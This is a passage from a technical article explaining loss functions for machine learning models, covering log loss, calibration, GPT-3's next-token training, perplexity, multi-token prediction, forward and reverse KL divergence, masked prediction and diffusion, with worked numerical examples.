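This is the forecast minus the outcome. If the next word is "cold", Model B's slopes are 0.98 for "hot", −0.99 for "cold" and 0.01 for "sweet", so a training step lowers the logit of "hot" and raises that of "cold" by about as much. Averaged over the source, the slope is p_k − q_k. For Model B, the average slopes are 0.38, −0.29 and −0.09, so training moves its forecast towards the true probabilities. For Model A, the average slope is zero for every word. Single examples still change Model A's logits, but the changes cancel out on average.

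Expected accuracy uses the probability itself instead of its logarithm, and the two gradients are related by a standard rule of calculus:

$$\nabla \ln p_y = \frac{1}{p_y}\, \nabla p_y$$

This holds for every parameter in the network, so on any single example the two objectives push the parameters in the same direction, but log loss pushes 1/p_y times as hard. If the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.01, log loss pushes 100 times as hard, while at 0.98 the two pushes are almost equal.

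Over many examples, the different weights make expected accuracy push the model in a different direction from log loss. Expected accuracy gives little weight to the cases where the model put a low probability on what occurred, so it favors the more common answer. At Model A, the average push from log loss is zero, but expected accuracy still pushes the logit of "hot" upwards, with an average slope of 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.46) = 0.084, where 0.46 is Model A's expected accuracy.

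### Certain labels and several right answers

Sometimes the input determines the label, as a clear image of a handwritten 7 does. Expected accuracy is then the probability the model assigns to that label, and both objectives are best when it is 1, although their gradients differ in size during training. This fits İrsoy's experiments on handwritten digits, where results from the two losses differed by less than a tenth of a point.

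Accuracy and log loss have different optima when one input has several legitimate outputs, as in the tea example, where expected accuracy favours "hot" alone. Such inputs are common in text, because most sentences have many valid continuations. Training towards a single answer may do a classifier little harm, but it would keep a language model from learning most of the continuations people write.

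A model that has learned the true probabilities can also make the best single guess, since its most probable answer is the Bayes classifier's choice. But a model can make the best single guess without having learned the true probabilities.

### Square loss in practice

Log loss is the default for training classifiers, although it has not proved the most accurate. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, trained the same networks with log loss and with square loss on text, speech and images. They kept the settings that other researchers had tuned for log loss, changing little besides the learning rate, and averaged five runs for each task. By their count, square loss was at least as accurate as log loss on 22 of 28 tasks, several of them ties.

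Most of the differences were small. On a task of judging whether two news sentences mean the same thing, square loss raised the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language network, from 82.1% to 83.8%. On one speech dataset it cut the share of misheard words from 10.6% to 9.8%. The largest drop in accuracy was on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, where one network fell from 77.0% to 74.6%. The two tasks closest to language modelling involved predicting characters or pieces of words. Square loss raised accuracy from 72.8% to 73.2% on one and lowered it from 77.5% to 76.7% on the other.

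Hui and Belkin removed the softmax in these experiments because it seemed to hinder training, so their square loss is not quite the Brier score of a forecast. The softmax may hinder training because it makes the slope of the Brier score small on bad errors. With two classes and a probability p on the right answer, that slope is 4p(1 − p)². At p = 0.01 it is only 0.04, while the slope of log loss is 0.99. Without the softmax, square loss keeps a large slope on bad errors, but the outputs can be negative and need not sum to 1.

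This hardly matters for a classifier that only has to name a category. But a language model draws its next word from its probabilities, so it would need some way to turn these outputs back into probabilities. Hui and Belkin also had to rescale the loss on most tasks with 42 or more classes, and they tested no task with more than 1,000 classes, far fewer than the number of tokens in a language model's vocabulary. They did not study calibration, arguing that the probabilities from networks trained on log loss are often unreliable anyway.

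### Overconfident classifiers

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. (Here the term describes forecasts, whereas "classification-calibrated" above describes losses.) The true probabilities are calibrated and minimise log loss, which is a reason to expect training on log loss to produce calibrated models.

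*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern networks trained with log loss were often poorly calibrated. It compared a 5-layer image network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

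To measure the mismatch, they sorted predictions into bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, and n is the total number of predictions. If 60 of 100 predictions fall in a bin with average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, and accuracy equals average confidence in the bins holding the other 40, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

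Their explanation is that each photograph usually appears in the training set with only one label, so its label looks certain even when very similar photographs belong to another category. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one run on CIFAR-100, the network's probabilities got worse late in training, as measured by log loss on test images, even though its test error fell from 29% to 27%.

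Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, as were networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. Calibration kept improving as weight decay increased, well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues did not claim to show that these factors cause miscalibration.

They also popularised temperature scaling, a correction that takes little computation and divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled examples, as *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes. The network should not have trained on these examples. In the tea example, the best T for Model B is about 4.2, which turns its probabilities into 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and lowers its log loss from 1.854 to 0.950. Its confidence in "hot" is now correct. Its log loss is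 still 0.052 nats above the entropy because it gives "cold" and "sweet" the same probability, which no single temperature can fix. Dividing by T never changes which answer has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still recommends temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective correction after training.

### When a proper loss gives calibration

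Miscalibration can also occur without overfitting. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with unlimited data. Half the inputs are labelled negative and spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are labelled positive and spread evenly from −1 to 3. An input between −1 and 1 is therefore equally likely to have either label, and the label of any input outside that range is certain. Logistic regression, a linear classifier trained on log loss, can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these data. Only half of the inputs it gives a probability of 0.7 are positive, while all of those it gives 0.9 are positive.

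Calibration alone doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. Logistic regression can represent a model that always answers 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated here but would have a higher log loss because it ignores the input.

Replacing every 0.7 with 0.5 would lower logistic regression's log loss, but no setting of its parameters makes that change without altering other predictions. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its output would lower its expected loss. If events predicted with probability v occur with some other frequency, replacing v with that frequency lowers the loss. If every v already matches its frequency, no replacement can lower it, because the loss is proper. A perfectly calibrated model may still be far from the true probabilities.

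Real networks come close to this condition at best, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. For log loss with two classes, let Δ be the most that a gradual adjustment of the logit could save, where "gradual" rules out sudden jumps and shifts of more than 4. Let ε be a measure of calibration error that, unlike ECE, doesn't change abruptly when predictions move slightly. Then

$$2\varepsilon^2 \le \Delta \le 4\varepsilon$$

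If no such adjustment could save more than 0.02 nats, the calibration error is at most 0.1.

A deep network can carry out this sort of adjustment within its own layers, so Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that a well-trained network should already have made any adjustment that lowers its loss. The reduction in loss has to be measured on the data distribution, not on the training set. Older image networks fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images. Newer networks are trained on huge datasets, so the two losses are much closer.

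The evidence on newer image networks partly supports this. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the best recent ones are more accurate and better calibrated than their predecessors. But neither model size nor the amount of pretraining data and time fully explains the differences between families of networks. The design of the network seems to matter too, which a theory based mainly on dataset size would not predict.

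Researchers also disagree about how well calibrated individual models are. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) quotes a finding that CLIP, a network that can sort images into categories it had no specific training on, is well calibrated for its accuracy. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) cites another study that found CLIP miscalibrated when used this way. Anyone who relies on a classifier's probabilities should therefore check them on new data from the intended use, even if it was trained on a proper loss.

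## How GPT-3's loss models text

Developers train a language model by applying log loss to its prediction of each token in a text. GPT-3 is a good example to follow step by step because OpenAI published its data sources and training settings. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

### From documents to tokens

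A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens. GPT-3 uses the same method as its predecessor GPT-2, which Radford, Wu and colleagues describe in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The method starts with the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text, and merges adjacent tokens that often occur together into new ones until the vocabulary has 50,257 entries. A common word becomes a single token and a rare one splits into several. Every text is a string of bytes, so the model can give a probability to any text.

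GPT-3 can take in 2,048 tokens at once. The number of possible passages of that length has more than 9,600 digits, so nobody could estimate a separate probability for each. The chain rule of probability breaks the problem into small steps:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The rule is exact and assumes nothing about language. A model that can predict the next token after any beginning therefore also has a probability for every whole passage. Suppose that each word of "The tea was hot" is one token and that a model makes these predictions:

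| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of document) | The | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| The | tea | 0.001 | 6.908 |
| The tea | was | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| The tea was | hot | 0.6 | 0.511 |

The four probabilities multiply to 0.000006, the probability of the sentence. The four losses add up to 12.02 nats, which is minus the logarithm of 0.000006, and their average is 3.01 nats per token. Training lowers this average over the whole collection of text:

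$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here N is the number of tokens. The loss of a passage is the sum of the losses of its tokens, so the proof that true probabilities give the lowest log loss applies to whole passages as well as single words. The best possible model therefore reproduces the source's distribution over passages.

During training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text. If the text begins "The tea" and the model gives "dog" a much higher probability than "tea" after "The", its loss on "tea" is high, but it still makes the next prediction from "The tea". Researchers call this teacher forcing. It makes training efficient because the whole passage is available in advance, so the computer can process all 2,048 positions at the same time.

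When the model writes text, however, it continues from the tokens it has already generated. Critics point out that small errors can then build up. If a model goes wrong on 1% of tokens, it has only a 37% chance of writing 100 tokens without an error. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) separates this problem from another, in which teacher forcing fails to produce an accurate next-token predictor in the first place.

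OpenAI packed short documents together to fill each 2,048-token sequence and put an end-of-text token between them. In the example, "The" would come after that token. GPT-3's predictions could still use the unrelated document before the token, and the model had to learn to disregard that document. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on two large models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes hiding the other documents from the model instead.

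The formula gives every token the same weight. In a medical text, the number in a dosage counts as much as the comma after it. Brown and colleagues list this among the limitations of their objective, which "lacks a notion of what is most important to predict".

### From Shannon to GPT-3

People treated text as draws from a probability distribution long before neural language models. Claude Shannon did so in 1948 when he founded information theory, and he produced imitation English by letting each letter or word depend on the one or two before it. In 1951 he had people guess a text letter by letter, and used their guesses to estimate that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per letter (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

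For decades afterwards, most language models were n-gram models, which estimate probabilities by counting. A three-word model, for example, estimates the probability of "hot" after "tea was" by dividing the number of times "tea was hot" appears in its data by the number of times "tea was" appears. It ignores everything before the last two words. It also gives a probability of zero to any combination missing from its data, so the log loss is infinite if that combination appears later. Engineers avoided this by mixing the counts for longer and shorter contexts.

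Radford and colleagues cite two sources for the chain-rule formulation, Jelinek and Mercer's 1980 work on such models and a 2003 paper by Bengio and colleagues, who replaced the counts with a neural network. Unlike a table of counts, a network can apply what it learns from "the tea was" to "the coffee was".

OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018, had about 117 million parameters and a context of 512 tokens. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and a context of 1,024 tokens. Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3's pretraining as similar to GPT-2's, with a larger model, more varied data and longer training.

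### Choosing the distribution

Log loss moves a model towards the distribution of its training data, and in GPT-3's case people at OpenAI put that distribution together. Brown and colleagues give the following mixture, to which the third column adds each source's share of all the tokens available:

| Source | Tokens available | Share of tokens | Weight in training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
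| Common Crawl (filtered web pages) | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

The weights add up to 101%, presumably because of rounding. Some of the pass counts also don't match the weights. For example, 22% of 300 billion tokens is 66 billion, which would be 3.5 passes through WebText2 instead of 2.9.

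OpenAI sampled text more often when it came from sources it considered better, so a Wikipedia article had nearly eight times as much influence on the average loss as a Common Crawl page of the same length. Brown and colleagues accepted a little overfitting to the repeated sources in exchange for better text.

GPT-3's developers also filtered Common Crawl from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes. They trained a logistic regression classifier to tell curated text, such as WebText and Wikipedia, from unfiltered web pages. The classifier gave each page a score s between 0 and 1, and they kept the page with probability (2 − s)⁻⁹, which is 42% for a score of 0.9, about 2.6% for 0.5 and 0.2% for 0.

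The original WebText came from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. Reddit users' preferences therefore affected GPT-3's data in two ways, through the weight given to WebText2 and through the filter.

GPT-3 also learned social patterns from this text. Brown and colleagues gave it prompts such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probabilities it assigned to male and female words as continuations. The male words were more probable for 83% of the occupations. A low log loss requires these probabilities to match how people write about each job, not the actual share of men in it.

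A model can also do badly on text that differs from its training data. GPT-2 beat the best earlier results on seven of eight language modelling datasets without training on any of them. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, whose sentences are shuffled. Radford and colleagues think GPT-2 did poorly there partly because shuffling removes all connections between neighbouring sentences.

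### Perplexity and bits per byte

Researchers usually report the loss of a language model as its perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model does as well as if it always had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. The four-token sentence above has a perplexity of about 20. In the earlier tea example, perplexity is 2.45 for Model A and 6.39 for Model B. A model that gave each of the three possible words a probability of one third would have a perplexity of 3. Model B does worse than this, even though it always picks the most common word.

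On the Penn Treebank, an old collection of news text, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 per word without training on it. GPT-2 had scored 35.8, so GPT-3 gave the actual words about 1.7 times as much probability on average. Brown and colleagues skipped several newer benchmarks because the text of those benchmarks was in the training data.

Perplexities per token are only comparable between models that split text into tokens in the same way. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and its tokens average 4 bytes, while another has a loss of 1.5 nats per token and its tokens average 3 bytes. Both models have a total loss of 6 nats on 12 bytes of text, because the first needs three tokens to cover it and the second needs four. But the second has a much lower perplexity, 4.48 compared with 7.39.

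Bits per byte removes this difference by dividing the loss by the length of the text:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{b \ln 2}$$

Here b is the average number of bytes per token. Both models score 0.72 bits per byte. A good predictor can serve as a compressor, and at this score it would shrink a text to about an eleventh of its usual size of 8 bits per byte.

A related measure, bits per character, allows a rough comparison with Shannon's range for English. GPT-2 scored 0.98 on Wikipedia text reduced to lower-case letters and spaces, which is within that range, although Shannon used a different text.

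*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) disputes the common claim that bits per byte is independent of the tokeniser. The score is the number of tokens per byte multiplied by the model's average loss in bits per token, and both depend on the tokeniser. Radford and colleagues had already found that models trained to predict single bytes of WebText were not competitive with models that predicted larger units. Bits per byte puts two models on the same scale, but it scores each model together with its tokeniser.

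### Tasks inside text

The training data for GPT-2 included this passage: "I hate the word 'perfume,'" Burr says. "It's somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" A model has to translate "perfume" to give "parfum" a high probability. On other sentences, it can lower its loss by recalling a date, adding up a bill or working out who "she" refers to. More varied text contains more of these tasks.

Radford and colleagues make this argument more precise. Suppose a text contains an instruction to translate, an English sentence and its French translation. An ordinary translation system trains only on the log loss of the French tokens, while a language model trains on the log loss of every token. A model that has the true probabilities for all the tokens also has them for the French ones, so the best language model is also the best translator under this loss.

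Training may not produce a model close to this ideal. In Radford and colleagues' early experiments, sufficiently large language models could learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with direct supervision.

GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the general knowledge questions in TriviaQA with no examples in the prompt, and 71.2% with some. But when Brown and colleagues asked it to restore words spelled backwards, it got only 0.4% right. Predicting ordinary text rarely requires this, and GPT-3 receives text as tokens rather than individual letters.

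Log loss also scores only the continuations that appear in the data. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "When driving, it is not safe to drink", which can be continued with "alcohol". Training on that sentence doesn't directly teach a model that "alcohol" should be unlikely when the "not" is removed. Richardson and colleagues found that pretrained models did poorly on tests of this kind of consistency, and that larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones.

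### LAMBADA

Brown and colleagues report both accuracy and perplexity for LAMBADA, a test in which the model must predict the last word of a passage. People can do this only if they have read the sentences before the last one.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier results | 68.0% | 8.63 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 76.2% | 3.00 |
| GPT-3, one example | 72.5% | 3.35 |
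| GPT-3, several examples | 86.4% | 1.92 |

The two earlier results come from different models, and the perplexity of 8.63 is GPT-2's. Radford and colleagues found that most of GPT-2's wrong guesses were valid continuations of the sentence but could not have ended it. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the next word had to be the last, so GPT-2 spread probability over everything that might come next, as its training objective rewards.

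Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 several example passages before the test passage, each ending in a blank followed by the missing word. From these examples GPT-3 could infer that exactly one word was missing. Accuracy rose by ten points, and the typical probability of the right word (its geometric mean) rose from 0.33 to 0.52. The examples changed the model's predictions without changing its parameters, because the probability of each word depends on the preceding text. A single example lowered both accuracy and the typical probability, perhaps because it was not enough to establish the pattern.

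Some of the test passages were also in GPT-3's training data. Brown and colleagues flagged 43% of the test passages as possible overlaps, but GPT-3's accuracy on the rest was 86.0%, almost the same as on the full set.

### What next-token accuracy would teach

Training only on next-token accuracy does not reward an ideal learner for representing second-best continuations, such as "cold" in the tea example, so its predictions can't be combined into the probability of a whole text. If 40% of the replies in some source are "Yes." and the other 60% begin with "It", followed by one of ten equally common words, the best guess for the first token is "It". But each reply that starts with "It" has a probability of at most 0.06, while "Yes." has a probability of 0.4, so a model that always chooses the most common next token would never write the most common reply. A model trained well on log loss can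 compare complete replies because it estimates the probability of each token, and these multiply to the probability of the reply.

Brown and colleagues relied on GPT-3's probabilities for tokens other than the most likely one when they tested it on multiple-choice questions. They computed the probability of each option as a continuation of the question and chose the option with the highest, usually after adjusting for length. Often none of the options is the most likely continuation, so a model that predicted only the top token could not rank them.

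### People and models at the same task

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with language models on accuracy and log loss. In the first experiment, 60 people read random web text and guessed one token at a time, seeing the correct token after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same dataset, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant.

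Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap may come from the unfamiliar way tokenisers split words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably, though they could not say how much of this was due to tokenisation.

Perplexity is harder to measure in people, because nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for every token. Shlegeris and colleagues asked instead for comparisons between two tokens. If h(x) is the probability a person would give to token x, then

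$$h(y) = \left(\sum_x \frac{h(x)}{h(y)}\right)^{-1}$$

For example, someone who thinks "cold" is half as likely as "hot", and "sweet" a sixth as likely, must give "hot" a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.167) = 0.6. The full sum would need 50,000 comparisons, so the researchers drew a few likely tokens from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. They then weighted the answers to make up for the tokens left out. The scoring used a form of log loss, so players did best by giving their honest odds.

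By this estimate, people had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small. The estimate is rough because it rests on 120 prompts, assumes that all 54 participants share the same probabilities, and uses answers limited to eleven values between 1% and 99%. Some participants found the scoring confusing. Log loss also penalises people for expressing their uncertainty badly, which Shlegeris and colleagues think explains part of the result. The accuracy result is more convincing because it needs none of these assumptions.

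People are worse than GPT-2 at predicting the next token, even though they write much better. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to cover all the plausible ones. A broad memory for names and facts also helps with prediction. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* adds that a model can be better than people at this task and still be poor at planning.

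GPT-3's accuracy was 56%, so its top prediction was wrong for 44% of the tokens, and the probabilities it gave to other tokens matter for nearly half of them.

### What developers now add

Next-token log loss is still the main objective in pretraining. *NITP* (2026) calls it the dominant approach for modern large language models, and Richardson and colleagues say modern pretraining relies on it. Companies that don't publish their methods may have changed the objective more than outsiders know. DeepSeek, which publishes its methods, trained its two V4 models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, over a hundred times as many as GPT-3.

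The most common addition is multi-token prediction. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, gave a network several output heads, one for each of the next few tokens. From "The tea", the first head predicts "was" and the second predicts "hot" without seeing "was". Most of the network is shared between the heads. With K extra heads, the total loss is usually a weighted sum:

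$$L = L_{\text{next}} + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k$$

*DeepSeek-V4* reports predicting one extra token, with a weight λ of 0.3 for most of training, falling to 0.1 near the end. If the model gives "was" a probability of 0.2 and "hot" a probability of 0.05, the loss at "The tea" with λ = 0.3 is 1.609 + 0.3 × 2.996 = 2.51 nats. Each term is a log loss, so the ideal next-token probabilities stay the same, but the extra terms affect what a real network learns as it approaches them.

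Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes to predict several tokens at once on computer code. This improved the large models but made the small ones worse. The model with 13 billion parameters solved 12% more problems on one coding test and 17% more on another than a model trained to predict only the next token. The benefit was less clear on ordinary text. A model with 7 billion parameters did no better on multiple-choice tests when trained to predict two tokens at once, and slightly worse with four.

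*KORMo* (2025), which describes an open Korean language model, compared the two objectives on a small model and 60 billion tokens of text, and kept next-token prediction because it did better. This fits the earlier finding about small models, although the amount of text was also small.

The method can also speed up text generation, because the extra head drafts a token in advance and the main head checks it. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main head accepted the drafted token 85% to 90% of the time, and the model produced text 1.8 times as fast. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next among the models that have adopted DeepSeek's design, and *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* adds Nemotron 3 and Kimi K3.

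The extra loss can also interfere with the main one. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* splits the extra loss's gradient into two parts. One pulls the extra head towards the forecast that the main head will make one step later, after seeing more of the text. The other is mostly noise from the particular token that came next. Removing the noisy part from the updates to the shared network lowered next-token perplexity at every size tested, from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

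Two other methods keep the usual next-token loss and add a second one. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trains the model to predict the order in which tokens will appear, and *NITP* trains it to predict a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the next token.

DeepSeek-V4 has another small loss, with a weight of 0.0001, that spreads the work evenly over different parts of the network. Its training also uses fill-in-the-middle, which moves a piece from the middle of a document to the end so that the model predicts it from the text on both sides. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 was at a disadvantage on fill-in-the-blank tasks because it processed text only from left to right. Fill-in-the-middle addresses this without changing the loss formula.

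## Other ways to fit a data distribution

Log loss is only one measure of how close a model is to its data distribution. Most such measures, like the proper scoring rules, give the true probabilities the best score but differ in how they rank imperfect models.

### Two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence, the extra log loss from using the wrong probabilities, is not symmetric. Swapping the true probabilities q and the model's probabilities p gives a different number:

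$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k} \qquad\qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Forward KL, on the left, averages over what the source produces, while reverse KL, on the right, averages over what the model produces. Training on log loss minimises forward KL.

Model B from the tea example assigns far too much probability to "hot". Its forward KL is 0.956 nats, which is how much higher its log loss is than Model A's. Its reverse KL is only 0.424 nats, because "cold" and "sweet" make up 2% of the model's output and so barely affect the average.

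Models E and F are extreme examples of the difference. Model E always answers "hot". Model F has the three real words in the right proportions but assigns 10% probability to "purple", which never follows "The tea was" in this source.

| Model | hot, cold, sweet, purple | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01, 0 | 0.956 | 0.424 |
| E | 1, 0, 0, 0 | infinite | 0.511 |
| F | 0.54, 0.27, 0.09, 0.1 | 0.105 | infinite |

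Forward KL heavily penalizes a model for missing outcomes that occur in the data, and reverse KL for producing outcomes that don't. Model E's reverse KL is −ln 0.6. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that, in general, if a distribution has several separate peaks and a model reproduces only one of them, the model's reverse KL is minus the logarithm of that peak's share of the probability.

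### One bell curve and two peaks

The direction matters most when a model is too simple for its data. Suppose a café serves 70% of its tea hot, at around 65 °C, and 30% iced, at around 5 °C. The temperatures in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The model is a single bell curve, so training can adjust only its centre and width.

Forward KL is lowest when the curve has the same mean and standard deviation as all the data, 47 °C and 28 degrees. This curve covers both peaks, but about 38% of its samples fall between 20 and 50 °C, where the café serves only about 0.1% of its cups. Reverse KL is lowest when the curve sits on the larger peak, at 65 °C with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. All its samples are plausible temperatures for hot tea, and it practically never produces one for iced tea.

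The choice can also depend on where training starts. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) points out that reverse KL has a local optimum near each peak in examples like this. In the café example, gradient descent that starts near the iced peak may stay there, even though the curve on that peak has a reverse KL of 1.20 nats and the curve on the hot peak has only 0.36.

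The wide curve's log loss is about 20 nats per cup lower than that of the narrow curve on the hot peak, because iced tea lies 12 standard deviations from the narrow curve's centre.

*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) argues that reverse KL is the better objective when the goal is realistic samples. A person who looks at samples one at a time will notice an implausible one but cannot tell what is missing. If the person's sense of what is plausible matches the true distribution, the average implausibility of the samples is −Σ p_k ln q_k. A model could minimise this by always producing the most likely output, so Huszár subtracted the model's entropy, which gives reverse KL.

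Computing reverse KL requires the true probability of whatever the model produces, whereas log loss requires only examples from the source. That true probability is unknown for a sentence the model has just generated.

### When the direction matters less

Both directions lead to the same answer if the model can represent the true distribution and training finds it, because both divergences are then zero. This would happen in the café example if the model were a mixture of two bell curves. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) adds that the two directions have nearly the same gradient once the model is close to its target, so training follows nearly the same path from that point.

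Zucchet and Linderman studied distillation, in which engineers train a small "student" model to copy the probabilities of a larger "teacher". Reverse KL is practical here because the teacher can supply a probability for any token. Their simplest student was a single layer with a vocabulary of 64 tokens. When it had few contexts to learn, its entropy matched the teacher's with either direction of KL. With more contexts than it could fit, forward KL raised its entropy above the teacher's and reverse KL lowered it. When the task was even harder, or the teacher's probabilities were very spread out, reverse KL raised the entropy too, so it doesn't always produce a narrow model.

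In practice, students are often much smaller than their teachers, and *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the conditions for forward and reverse KL to agree rarely hold in language model distillation. In one test in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a student with 546 million parameters reached a log loss of 2.42 nats with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. This difference is large, but log loss is the measure that forward KL is designed to improve. Reverse KL might have done better in a test of how plausible the students' samples were.

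Reinforcement learning is another exception. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in either direction can still favour a single kind of answer, because the reward changes the target distribution.

### Masked prediction

Next-token prediction factors a text's probability from left to right. BERT, which Google released in 2018, instead learns to fill in blanks. Its training hides about 15% of the tokens and applies log loss to the model's guesses:

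$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_M \sum_{t \in M} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{\setminus M})$$

Here M is the set of hidden positions, and the model sees the tokens at all the others. Training fits the model to the distribution of each hidden token given the visible text on both sides. This method suits tasks such as classifying a finished sentence, where the whole text is available.

But multiplying these predictions doesn't give the probability of a text. Suppose half the sentences in a source are "The tea was hot" and half are "The beer was cold". Given "The ___ was ___", a perfect model predicts "tea" and "beer" at 50% each for the first blank, and "hot" and "cold" at 50% each for the second. If a program fills both blanks at once from these probabilities, half its sentences will be "The tea was cold" or "The beer was hot", which never occur in the source. The program can avoid this by filling one blank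 before predicting the other, but that takes an extra step.

### The variational lower bound

Some models explain data through a hidden variable z. To generate a picture, for example, such a model first draws z, which might determine the subject and the lighting, and then draws the pixels given z. The probability of a picture x is a sum over every possible z, and for a large model nobody can compute that sum. Engineers therefore train a second network r, which guesses z from x, and use the inequality

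$$\ln p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim r(z \mid x)}\big[\ln p(x \mid z)\big] - \text{KL}\big(r(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the variational lower bound. Variational autoencoders, a family of image models, train both networks to raise it. The first term is higher when the model can reconstruct the picture from z, and the second keeps the guesses for z close to the values the model would draw on its own.

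A small example shows how tight the bound is. Let z be the season, winter or summer with equal probability, and let tea be hot 90% of the time in winter and 30% in summer. Tea is hot 60% of the time overall, so the log loss on "hot" is 0.511. Given hot tea, the true probability of winter is 0.75, and the bound is exact if r assigns winter that probability. If r always assigns it 0.5, the bound puts the loss at 0.655. The decomposition in *Sample as You Infer* (2023) shows that this gap of 0.144 nats is the reverse KL divergence, from r to the true probabilities of the seasons.

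The objective is therefore log loss plus a penalty for hidden variables that are hard to predict with r. If r is flexible enough, the penalty vanishes and the ideal model is the same as under log loss.

### Diffusion

Most well-known image generators of recent years use diffusion. During training, a program mixes a picture x with random noise ε, and a network estimates the noise from the result:

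$$x_t = a_t x + b_t \varepsilon, \qquad L = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\varepsilon,\,t}\,\big\| \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \big\|^2$$

The numbers a_t and b_t set how much of the picture remains at noise level t. The training loss is a reweighted form of the variational bound, with the noisy versions of the picture as the hidden variables. It is lowest when the network predicts the average noise consistent with each noisy picture. Together, these averages at all noise levels determine the distribution of pictures. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time.

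For text, the usual form of noise is a mask. Masked diffusion hides each token with probability t, where t can be anything from 0 to 1, and trains a model to fill in the blanks:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i \text{ hidden}} -\ln p_\theta(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\right]$$

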